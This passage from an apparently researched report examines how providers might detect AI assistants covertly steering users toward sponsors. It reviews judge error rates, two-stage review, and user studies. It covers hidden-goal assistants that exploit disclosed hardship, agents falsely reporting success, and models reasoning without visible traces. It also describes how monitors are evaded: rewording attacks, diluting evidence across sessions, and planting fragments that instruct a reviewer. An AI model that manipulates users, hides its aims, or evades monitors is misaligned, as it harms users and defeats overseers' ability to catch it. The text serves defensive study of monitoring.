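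A judge's false positive rate evidently depends as much on its instructions and what it reads as on the model. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies in *Unknown Unknowns* when it had no description. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of 20 judges on chats with AI companions, the same model wrongly flagged 90%. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest rate there, 3%. A provider therefore has to measure a judge's error rate on its own traffic rather than take it from a published test. Low rates are also hard to measure. *Unknown Unknowns* has about 2,000 harmless replies, so a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about two false alarms on them, probably fewer than the number of labels the human checkers would dispute.

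Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied assistants that a company has secretly told to sell something. In their example, an airline customer says money is tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

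The researchers built 540 such scenarios. They recorded which of two options each of 15 models preferred, then made the other option the company's goal. Fourteen of the models pushed the goal, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies. The judges then had to distinguish ordinary sales talk from pushes that exploited something the customer had disclosed. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash were correct about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small models that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone, and 83% when they also read the customer's message.

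So training a detector helps more than using a more capable general-purpose judge, at least for a known pattern. The gain shrinks when the pattern is new. Detectors trained on three kinds of disclosure, such as distress or lack of money, and tested on a fourth had an AUROC of 73%, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of examples covering all four.

More reasoning by the judge does not reliably help either. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it often led the judge to treat manipulative replies as benign. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a related weakness in judges used to detect agents that falsely report success. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when given the complete task specification, and reasoning models did no better. The judges treated long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence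 that the agent had finished the task. An assistant that looks up a dozen flights before recommending the partner's would probably mislead them in the same way.

No published test seems to have used the strongest models of late 2026 to judge covert influence, and one of them may be much better than the models tested so far. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations, down from 19% for GPT-4.1, but its recall was also lower. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a judge with GPT-5.4's recall could wrongly flag only about 0.07% of harmless conversations for half its flags to be right.

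### A cheap filter and a second look

A provider could instead run a fast filter over everything and send what it flags to a slower, more careful reviewer. Jiang and colleagues recommend something like this, with one detector to screen replies and another to confirm the exploitation, but they tested the detectors only separately, not in sequence.

Precision improves when two judges must both flag a conversation. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, the odds that any one of them is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the judge's recall divided by its false positive rate, which for GPT-5.4 is 0.73 / 0.10, or 7.3. A second flag from an equally good judge whose errors are independent multiplies the odds by 7.3 again, to about 53 to 999. Precision is then 5%, and both judges flag 53% of the harmful conversations.

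A stricter filter at the start does better. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on agents that falsify their results. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of the falsifying runs. If those rates held for whole conversations with a compromised assistant, and GPT-5.4 reviewed whatever the probe flagged, the chain would catch 41% of the harm with a precision of about 17%. Investigators could manage with that precision, which means about one flag in six is correct. An even stricter filter would do worse. When set to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 19% of falsifying runs, and the chain's precision would drop to 12%.

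This depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes, and they probably won't. The filter wrongly flags harmless conversations that look suspicious, and they will look suspicious to a second reviewer reading the same text too. The detector of hijacked agents from the last section flagged harmless runs more than three times as often when they resembled attacks. If GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged half of the probe's false alarms instead of a tenth, precision would fall from 17% to 4%.

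Human reviewers might make different mistakes from a model's, but they are expensive. GPT-5.4 alone would flag about 100,000 of every million conversations, which would take more than 8,000 hours to read at five minutes each. Reviewers would also need evidence that the filter lacked, such as that day's fares or a list of which firms pay commission. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms make companies register their commercial goals, so that reviewers could check whether a push had a sponsor. Someone who had secretly tampered with an assistant for their own benefit would not register, but a firm that the assistant kept favouring without a registered deal would at least stand out.

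Two-stage review therefore helps when the harm shows in the text. How much it helps depends mainly on what extra information the second reviewer has.

### Harm that no single reply contains

False alarms and missing descriptions are problems in any search for rare misconduct. Slow extraction adds another, because the harmful reply may have nothing visibly wrong with it. *Unknown Unknowns* does not test this. Its manipulative replies are meant to show their behaviour openly, so a good enough judge could in principle detect it.

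Srivastav and colleagues call their setting a best case because the manipulation is overt, fits in a single reply, and belongs to one clearly defined category. They argue that detection must be strictly harder in real use. This argument is convincing for a judge who sees one reply at a time, since a reason like "the layover is shorter" hides manipulation much better than constant praise for Mercedes. It is less convincing for monitoring as a whole, because a monitor could link together thousands of replies from a deployed assistant, which the judges in the experiment could not do.

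In an experiment closer to this problem, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a detector could distinguish a push that came from the company's secret goal from one that the model made on its own. When the assistants pursued the goal openly, the detectors' AUROC was about 94%, where 50% is chance. When the researchers told the assistants to hide the goal and write like neutral advisers, it fell to 61% for the models used in training and 53% for new ones. For assistants told to give only plain facts, it was 48%. Two people who tried the task on 50 of the hidden-goal replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

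Training on examples of hidden goals raised the figure from 53% to 84%, so the replies did contain traces of those goals. But these assistants pushed options that the model would normally reject. The researchers kept a scenario only if the model normally chose the same option at least 80% of the time. Carol's assistant acts only when two options are nearly equal, and the filter would have removed such cases.

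If harmful and harmless replies read exactly alike, a judge will flag both at the same rate, so neither a second review nor a count of flags over six months can help.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) describes an experiment close to this limit. Amram gave a small model, Olmo 3 7B, a hidden instruction saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity here, so it should be helpful and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday moral questions, such as what to do about getting too much change from a cashier. Amram removed every answer with a suspicious word or any noticeable misconduct. GPT-4.1 then saw the remaining answers, along with the hidden instruction and the ordinary one, and had to identify which instruction had produced them. Its AUROC was 0.48, about chance, even when its scores were summed over 30 answers.

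The answers did differ, but in ways the judge could not detect. Amram used the base model, the version of Olmo from before its training as an assistant, to measure the probability of each answer after each of two introductions. One introduction described an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user, and the other described an ordinary assistant. Summing the log-likelihood ratios over 30 answers, as in Wald's test, gave an AUROC of 0.94.

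The result is encouraging for detecting slow extraction, but the experiment tested a quite different case. Its assistant had a secret wish and did no harm, while a compromised assistant might do harm without any unusual wish that affects its writing. The method also needs a specific suspicion, so a monitor would have to name the bank involved. An introduction saying only that the assistant had a hidden intention picked out the secretly harmful model, but it worked just as well for a model instructed to love owls. Amram concludes that such an introduction mostly detects the presence of some instruction, and nearly every deployed assistant has one.

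### Reading the model's reasoning

A reviewer of a single conversation may also have the model's reasoning as evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider can read it even when the user cannot. If a compromised assistant writes "these two are close, so choose the partner" before recommending a flight, the reviewer can see the motive that the reply conceals.

How long this will last is uncertain. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, and presented this as reassuring. By November, another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), had concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grew more capable. In December, the UK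 AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that models were solving harder problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could do this with maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from 6 minutes for earlier models.

Finding the word "partner" in the reasoning is still strong evidence of tampering, but a reviewer learns little from finding nothing suspicious. Choosing between two similar flights takes far less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, so a compromised model would need to write down very little. If someone has rigged the shopping search instead of the model, the reasoning will show no sign of it, because the model never saw the cheaper flight.

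## Experiments on whether users notice being steered

A user has evidence that a reviewer lacks. Carol knows what she wanted, sees the bill and talks to the same assistant every day. If enough users noticed that something was wrong, a provider could investigate their complaints instead of monitoring everyone, much as companies rely on tips to uncover fraud. But in experiments where chatbots steer people, few notice, and complaints from those who do would be hard to tell apart from complaints by people whose assistants are honest.

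### A bookshop with secret sponsors

The closest evidence comes from two preregistered experiments (the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance). Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 US eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books it showed them as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

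Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b. The researchers tested four versions of the assistant. One listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The other three tried to persuade the user to choose the sponsored book. One of these had no further instructions, one was told to hide what it was doing, and one came with a warning to the user and a "Sponsored" label on the book.

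Participants then answered a survey on whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's accuracy score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. A participant who named two books and was right about one scored 50%, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy, all participants | Accuracy, those who noticed bias |
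|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 24.4% |
| Assistant, sponsored book listed first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 37.6% |
| Assistant that persuaded | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 80.1% |
| Assistant that persuaded and hid it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 68.0% |
| Assistant that persuaded, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 87.3% |

The persuading assistant sold sponsored books at nearly three times the rate of the search page, and more than three quarters of its users did not notice being steered. Those who did notice could usually name the books it had promoted. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded users.

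Satisfaction ratings did not reveal the steering either. Participants rated their experience with the persuading assistant at 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the neutral one, and were about equally confident that the book they had chosen suited them.

### What a complaint is worth

If everyone who said they had noticed bias had also complained, complaints would have come from 14.6% of users of the assistant that hid its persuasion and 10.7% of users of the neutral one. The neutral assistant did list sponsored books first, so complaints about it would have had some basis, but the users who reported bias were not much better than chance at identifying which books it had favoured. The 10.7% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate of complaints.

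If one user in 1,000 had a compromised assistant, only about one complaint in 730 would come from an affected user. Real complaints would be much rarer than these figures imply, because the survey asked everyone directly about bias and most people who vaguely suspect an assistant will never write to the company.

Memory is another source of false complaints. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that used a label to tell some participants, but not others, that they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% later said they had seen one.

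Complaints would be more useful if the provider pooled them. If the tampering were in the weights and reached every user, the share who noticed bias would rise from 10.7% to 14.6%. By Wald's formula, with a false-alarm rate (α) of 1%, the provider would need about 640 survey answers to detect that rise. This assumes that the rise is real, but it was not statistically significant in the experiment.

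The books that people named are better evidence. All users of the hidden persuader together had an accuracy score of 9.5%, significantly higher than the 3.6% for the neutral assistant. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random for each participant, so no single title could have stood out across users. In a real case, the same firm would benefit each time, and complaints that named products might cluster around it. But a provider that surveys its users, counts which firms they name and compares the counts with a baseline is already doing longitudinal monitoring.

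### What hiding costs the seller

Telling the assistant to hide its persuasion made the persuasion weaker as well as harder to see. Compared with the neutral assistant, the open persuader raised the share of users choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points, and the hidden one raised it by 13.8. The gain in accuracy scores fell from 14.3 points to 5.9. Both drops are about 60%, so hiding the persuasion didn't clearly increase sales for a given level of visibility. However, the margins of error are wide, and the hidden version ran about two weeks after the open one, with different participants.

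The seller still benefits from hiding, because it reduces true complaints but not false ones. Given the figures for noticing bias, a provider pooling survey answers would need about 80 users to detect the open persuader, which would have made about 28 extra sales by then. The hidden persuader would reach about 640 users and make nearly 90 extra sales before being detected. Small biases had the same advantage in the statistical theory.

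How the assistants persuaded users helps explain why so few noticed. Salvi and colleagues had three language models label the sales tactics in each book description, after checking the models' labels against human readers' labels. The assistants almost always praised the sponsored book, but this praise did not predict which users would choose it. The best predictors were doubts about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. These are correlations, since the researchers did not control which tactics the assistant used. Still, it is easier for users to discount gushing praise than to notice that a book they have never heard of has been undersold.

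The hidden persuader removed most of the difference in flat descriptions between sponsored books and the others, but it still wrote 29 more words about a sponsored book, down from 67. Few shoppers would count words, but software could easily measure the difference in length across thousands of conversations.

### Telling people

Labels had surprisingly little effect. When participants were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the book, 55.5% still chose a sponsored title, a drop too small to be statistically significant. Only 39.9% said they had noticed any bias or promotion, although the researchers had told all of them to expect it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the assistant's arguments. If so, the survey partly measured what people count as bias, because some who reported noticing none had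 seen the promotion and thought it normal.

Warning users about the assistant's aims seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduces persuasion. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more intrusive version on 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. In half of the study's conditions, an interface marked manipulative messages as they arrived and explained the tactic and the incentive behind it. People with this interface shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than people without it.

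Before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues tried an earlier chatbot on twelve volunteers. The volunteers often noticed the manipulation without help, so the researchers made it subtler. People can evidently notice crude manipulation, but an attacker can run the same kind of pilot and tone the assistant down until the volunteers stop noticing. A provider also can't warn users about a hidden aim it hasn't discovered, so these warnings are mainly useful after the tampering has been detected in some other way.

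Salvi and colleagues also measured how much people minded. Each participant could keep the chosen book or take $1 instead, once before learning about the sponsorship and again afterwards. Among the 403 users of the hidden persuader, 38.2% kept the book at first and 33.0% kept it after the researchers had explained everything. Twenty-four people switched to the dollar and three switched to the book. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it, which is reasonable, since a randomly sponsored book may be a good one. The result also suggests that many victims of slow extraction would not feel cheated by any single purchase, even if they knew the facts.

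### Months instead of minutes

The book experiment took participants about 11 minutes. Most of them preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so they had little reason to examine the advice closely. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, which a real shopper can do. Someone spending their own money over six months has more at stake and many more chances to notice a pattern, but may also come to trust the assistant more. Salvi and colleagues say repeated use could change the result in either direction.

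The longest experiment with a hidden agenda had only 22 participants, all adults. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), they chatted with an AI companion called Day for an average of nine sessions over 26 days. Before each session, a language model read the participant's whole chat history and set hidden goals for the conversation, such as exploring the participant's feelings of guilt. In interviews afterwards, before the researchers revealed these goals, 11 participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. Eight found it fake when Day kept returning to the same topics. One woman said Day dragged the conversation back to law school after she tried to change the subject.

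So repetition can give an agenda away. But Day's agenda consisted of pushy questions, which people feel directly. A preference for one bank appears in only a few conversations and always comes with a reason. The study also had no comparison group, and some people might say the same of a chatbot without hidden goals. The participants who sensed something had not worked out what it was, and all 22 saw their conversations differently once the researchers revealed it. One had thought that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but the researchers had programmed that version never to dig. A user who notices an assistant's advice changing could easily make the same mistake and attribute the change to personalization.

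In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. Users of the flattering assistant felt increasingly understood, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. They rated it as more helpful throughout and were more willing to act on its advice, but that willingness did not grow over the three weeks. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral assistant. Nobody stood to gain from the assistant's flattery, but the experiment does show people rating an assistant favourably while it does them a small, gradual harm.

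Other studies covered long periods but did not follow one user with one assistant throughout. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. They remained unaware that it was steering them and found it no less likable than a neutral chatbot, and their judgements had shifted further two weeks later. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses comments from an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers ran 34 AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for four months. The accounts posted over 1,500 comments, some under invented identities, and objections came only after the experiment had ended. Each reader may have seen only one or two comments, so this was a weak test of whether people notice an agenda as they become familiar with an AI.

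*When AI Persuades* (2026) provides some evidence that trust wears down. Trust fell slightly as people worked through a series of tasks in which an AI sometimes gave misleading explanations, and it was higher after runs of honest ones. Carol has about 19 honest conversations for every harmful one, so any suspicion has plenty of time to fade.

Whether users learn to distrust bad advice seems to depend on whether they find out it was bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant in five short conversations. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed consistently helpful assistants 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful ones 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%. A shopper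 may hear that a neighbour paid less for the same vacuum cleaner, but a saver doesn't get a statement showing how much interest she would have earned at another bank.

Even people who discover that the advice was wrong may not suspect tampering. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who had seen an assistant give four wrong answers in a row rated two explanations on a seven-point scale. They rated honest error 5.7 and instructions to mislead 5.9, although the researchers had told the assistant to mislead them. If Carol found out she had overpaid by $25 for the vacuum cleaner, she would probably report it as a mistake, and the company would probably apologise and correct it.

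## Experiments in joining evidence across conversations

Companies already catch misbehaving customers by reading many conversations together. In 2025, hackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and hid the attacks by splitting them into small tasks that looked like ordinary security work. Anthropic uncovered this by combining evidence from separate sessions, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

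Brown had earlier helped define stateful defences in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). These defences remember an account's past questions and answers, and block the account once they add up to misuse. In 2026, researchers tested four more elaborate systems. All four look for users who abuse an honest assistant, rather than assistants that abuse honest users like Carol. The tests still show which ways of linking conversations work and where they fail.

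### Grouping similar requests

Brown and colleagues first built an attack for their monitor to catch. In it, one model divides a hacking task among several others, which work from separate accounts and each receive only what looks like a routine engineering job. An ordinary monitor, which judges each conversation alone, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as attacks that kept the whole task in one conversation.

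The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. An LLM judge gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Software turns the request and the conversation so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It adds the request to the closest cluster of earlier requests from all accounts, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. The monitor adds up the highest suspicion scores in the cluster. Several moderate scores can pass the threshold together when none would alone.
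4. If the cluster passes the threshold, or the request itself looks very suspicious, another judge reads the request next to the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster and decides whether to block it.

Few requests reach the last step, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

To test it, the researchers hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations with coding and web-browsing agents. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests.

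| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Linking | 85% | 4.30% |

Linking helped at both scales, though Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this narrowing clearly, because its rows have different false positive rates, but it does show the task getting harder. Catching about 85% of campaigns meant wrongly blocking roughly 3% of harmless conversations at the smaller scale and 4.3% at the larger one. A real provider would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at 100 to 1, a false positive rate of 1.47%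 would block about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations that accompany 272 harmful ones.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changing vocabulary could split one attack across several clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in clusters and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems but concede that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

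In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary attempts to trick the model, because attackers reused the same tricks from different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer. This is encouraging for catching a compromised assistant, which would repeat itself across accounts even more than a human attacker does.

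### Why reading everything failed

A simpler approach is to give a capable model all of the conversations at once. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests this on CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of 54 invented histories of AI agents at work. In 26 histories, an attacker spreads an attack over several sessions. Another 14 are plainly harmless, and the last 14 are harmless but resemble an attack, for example because a long run of approvals ends with a request for one more. An attack history averages about 24 sessions, of which about four contain a piece of the attack.

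Azarafrooz compared three reviewers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first read each session alone, and the second read the whole log in order. The third read a memory of at most 50 messages, which a separate program had selected as the most unusual as the log came in. In a harder version of the benchmark, another model repeatedly reworded the suspicious sessions to get them past the single-session reviewer, while keeping details such as file names and web addresses. It succeeded for 90 of 113 sessions.

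| What the reviewer read | Attacks caught | Attacks caught after rewording | False alarms, plainly harmless | False alarms, resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The whole-log reviewer had the most information but still missed half of the reworded attacks, even though the rewording was aimed at a different reviewer. The longest log filled less than 15% of what the model could read at once, so lack of room did not cause the misses. Azarafrooz attributes them to dilution, with the model treating a few odd sessions as noise among dozens that looked like authorised work. In six of the reworded attacks, the model flagged a session when it read that session alone but cleared the whole history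 that contained it.

An attacker can also exploit a joined log by planting harmless-looking fragments in separate sessions that form an instruction to the reviewer when combined.

Azarafrooz says that with so few histories, the differences between reviewers could easily be due to chance. All the reviewers came from one family of models and used first-draft prompts. The six reversals are more convincing than the totals because they show the same model changing its verdict when harmless material surrounds the evidence.

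Carol's history would be harder than any of these. Only one in 20 of her conversations was harmful, compared with about one in six in the benchmark. Keeping only the most unusual messages probably wouldn't help, because recommending a flight with a shorter layover wasn't unusual.

### A checklist that never forgets

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, object to any memory that has to choose what to keep, since nobody knows in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter later. Their system, also named Magnet, keeps a permanent checklist for each user. Experts first break each kind of attack into components. A phishing attack, for instance, might need a page that captures passwords, an email and somewhere to host the page. After each session, a model reads only what the assistant produced and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The system combines the marks from all sessions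 with a logical OR:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Once a component is marked in any session, it stays marked. Magnet flags the user when enough components of one attack are marked.

On 336 test cases, a detector that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of attacks, with a precision of 96.2%. A detector that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, with a precision of 94.5%. Magnet caught 75.0%, and its overall score implies a precision of about 95%. Most of the improvement came from linking sessions at all, and relatively little came from the permanent checklist. Precision would be lower in real use, where attacks are rarer than in the balanced test set. If half of the test cases were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one user in 1,000 were an attacker, its precision would be about 2%.

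The checklist should help most when an attacker tries to crowd evidence out of a limited memory. Isak and Dressman copied the messages of one attack session up to 25 times and measured recall on 100 attacks. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the limited memory and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. The results in between were erratic, and at 15 copies the limited memory had higher recall than Magnet (71% against 62%). The limited memory's drop at 20 and 25 copies makes sense because it had room for only 20 messages.

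Magnet already reads the assistant's output, and Isak and Dressman suggest adapting it for cases where the user is the victim. The adapted system would track the user's state, such as a growing delusion, instead of what the user has obtained.

A permanent mark would be a poor record of slow extraction, however. A phishing kit needs each component only once, whereas a single recommendation of an overpriced vacuum cleaner proves nothing about an assistant. False marks would also accumulate. If the model wrongly marks an item in 1% of conversations, the chance that an honest assistant has that item marked after 240 conversations is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%. A checklist for Carol would have to count how often each item occurred and compare that count with the normal rate.

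### Accounts that move together

Khilar's monitor for distributed model extraction needs less prior knowledge of what misconduct looks like than the systems above, because it looks for accounts whose behaviour shifts in the same direction at the same time. It summarises the topics of each account's questions in a given week as a list of numbers, then subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks so that a popular topic doesn't stand out. For every pair of accounts, it calculates the cosine of the angle between their deviations, which is 1 if both deviate in exactly the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. It then finds the group with the strongest shared direction and compares that group's score with scores from past weeks.

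The method is robust because the cosine doesn't depend on how far each account deviates. An attacker can pad each account with ordinary questions, but this shrinks the deviation without changing its direction much.

Khilar designed the detector on one set of weeks, froze it, and wrote down 13 predictions before running it once on 17 later weeks. In each test, Khilar planted 50 cooperating accounts among real users' accounts. The detector raised false alarms in 1.9% of clean tests, compared with the intended 1%.

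| What the accounts sent | How often the detector raised the alarm |
|---|---|
| Questions from a training dataset | 100% |
| The same, half replaced by ordinary questions | 57% |
| Real users' questions, chosen to be useful to the attacker | 4% |
| A standard maths test, sent by a harmless group of ten accounts | 100% |
| The same maths test, sent by three accounts | 34% |

Two other versions of the detector caught none of the half-padded campaigns. When the frozen detector monitored every account active in a week instead of a sample, it caught 96% of these campaigns. As the harmless maths tests show, an alarm means only that some accounts share a purpose, and a person then has to find out what that purpose is.

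The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. They would make up 0.05% of a population of 100,000. In larger populations that Khilar assembled from real accounts, an earlier version of the detector caught every campaign when suspects made up 20% of the accounts, but none when they made up 0.5%.

The frozen detector is also the one that lost two thirds of its catch rate when campaigns grew slowly during the calibration weeks.

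### When the assistant is the suspect

Requests contain evidence when the user is the suspect, but Carol's are innocent, so any evidence is in the assistant's replies. Clustering by request, as Brown and colleagues do, would still help by putting everyone who asked about savings accounts in one group. A monitor could then check whether the assistant recommended the same bank to people with different needs. But their system sends a cluster to the final judge only after suspicion has built up, and recommendations that each score zero would never trigger that step. The trigger would have to be something countable, such as one bank's share of the answers in a cluster.

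Khilar's method might also work on replies. The monitor would compare each user's recommendations with those that similar users get, then look for users whose recommendations deviate towards the same firms. It would not need to know the beneficiary beforehand. Ignoring the size of the deviation would matter because a slow attack mixes altered recommendations with honest ones, much as the attackers in the test padded their questions with ordinary ones. Those attackers replaced half of their questions, while 95% of Carol's conversations were honest. With only twelve altered recommendations spread over several partners, the direction of her deviation might be too noisy to match with anyone else's.

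Some things are easier because the user is now the victim. Carol has no reason to open extra accounts or disguise her requests, and she might willingly supply a bill or a competitor's price. Blocking her account would achieve nothing, so a flag has to lead to an investigation of the assistant.

It also makes Carol's preferences harder to interpret. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that what people ask an assistant may partly reflect what it told them before. After the assistant has sent Carol to the same shop for three months, she may start asking for that shop by name, and the assistant will then seem to be doing what she asked when it recommends the shop. A monitor should therefore give extra weight to the first recommendation in each category, before the assistant has had much chance to shape her tastes.

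All four systems assume that the monitoring model is honest. If the provider also uses its main model as a judge, anyone who has tampered with that model may also have trained it to overlook the partners. Using another company's model would reduce this risk. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which describes a monitor that warns users about manipulative replies, argues that independent auditors should check the monitor as well as the assistant. The same study found that people who trust AI more are easier to manipulate and less aware of it, so a dishonest provider could use a large monitor's records to choose whom to target.

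A fault in the model's weights would affect every user, so the small share of suspects that defeated Khilar's detectors would no longer be a problem. But the provider would have no unaffected users for comparison and would have to compare model versions instead. The timing of harm can suggest a link to a particular version. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports of psychological harm, with onsets concentrated between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made one of its models excessively flattering, but more people were also using chatbots by then, which could explain the cluster just as well. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also found a change over time. Conversations in which the assistant steered the user grew longer, especially after the release of GPT-4o, but timing alone can't show what effect the release had.

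A provider can get better evidence by slowing down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watching whether the work moves elsewhere. In Khilar's simulation, this test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of harmless teams that did the same.

An assistant's provider could send a random share of shopping questions to an older model or a different search tool. Price cuts would affect both groups, so they could not explain a difference between them. Honest models also differ from one another, so a difference alone would not prove that the assistant was compromised. But if the difference appeared only for firms with the same backer, an innocent cause would be hard to find.

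### Counting behaviours in replies

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), is the nearest thing to a test of all this. It concerns psychological harm to users, which is hard to detect for the same reason as slow extraction. One affectionate reply is usually harmless, and whether a hundred of them do damage depends on the user. The researchers therefore detect eight behaviours that could lead to harm, rather than harm itself. These include claiming to have emotions, pleading with the user to keep chatting for the assistant's sake, and promising to agree with the user whatever happens.

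Their best detector tests two-stage review in practice. A simple classifier checks the embedding of each reply and flags any that might show one of the behaviours. An LLM judge then votes three times on each flagged reply, which counts as showing the behaviour only if most of the votes agree with the classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on about 47,000 replies elicited from AI models and checked the results against one person's labels.

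The two stages together had a precision of 86% and a recall of 76%, compared with 80% and 78% for the judge alone. The filter also reduced the judge's work by 73% on the test set and by 97% on 10,066 replies from WildChat, the public log of real conversations. It is unclear why the two stages flagged 1.5% of the WildChat replies when the judge alone flagged 0.4%, since the combined system should flag only replies that the judge also flags.

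Akpinar and colleagues then looked for patterns across replies in 705 conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion. After a reply with one of the behaviours, the next reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to show the same behaviour. They take this as support for longitudinal monitoring. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because some conversations probably contain far more of these behaviours than others, which alone would produce such a pattern even if the order of replies within each conversation were random. They also compared replies only within the same conversation, so the result doesn't show that linking conversations over months would work. They didn't test whether any pattern predicts harm, which they name as the most important next step.

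Still, the basic approach is suited to detecting a compromised assistant, because it counts narrowly defined behaviours in replies without deciding whether any single instance is wrong. For Carol, the behaviours would be plain facts such as "recommends a named firm" or "prefers the more expensive of two options". A model can probably recognise these more reliably than a claim to have emotions, on which all the detectors did poorly. The counts would be harder to interpret, though, because honest assistants also recommend firms often. A user who gets many of the eight behaviours studied stands out because, according to the two-stage detector, none of them appeared in more than 0.2% of WildChat replies.

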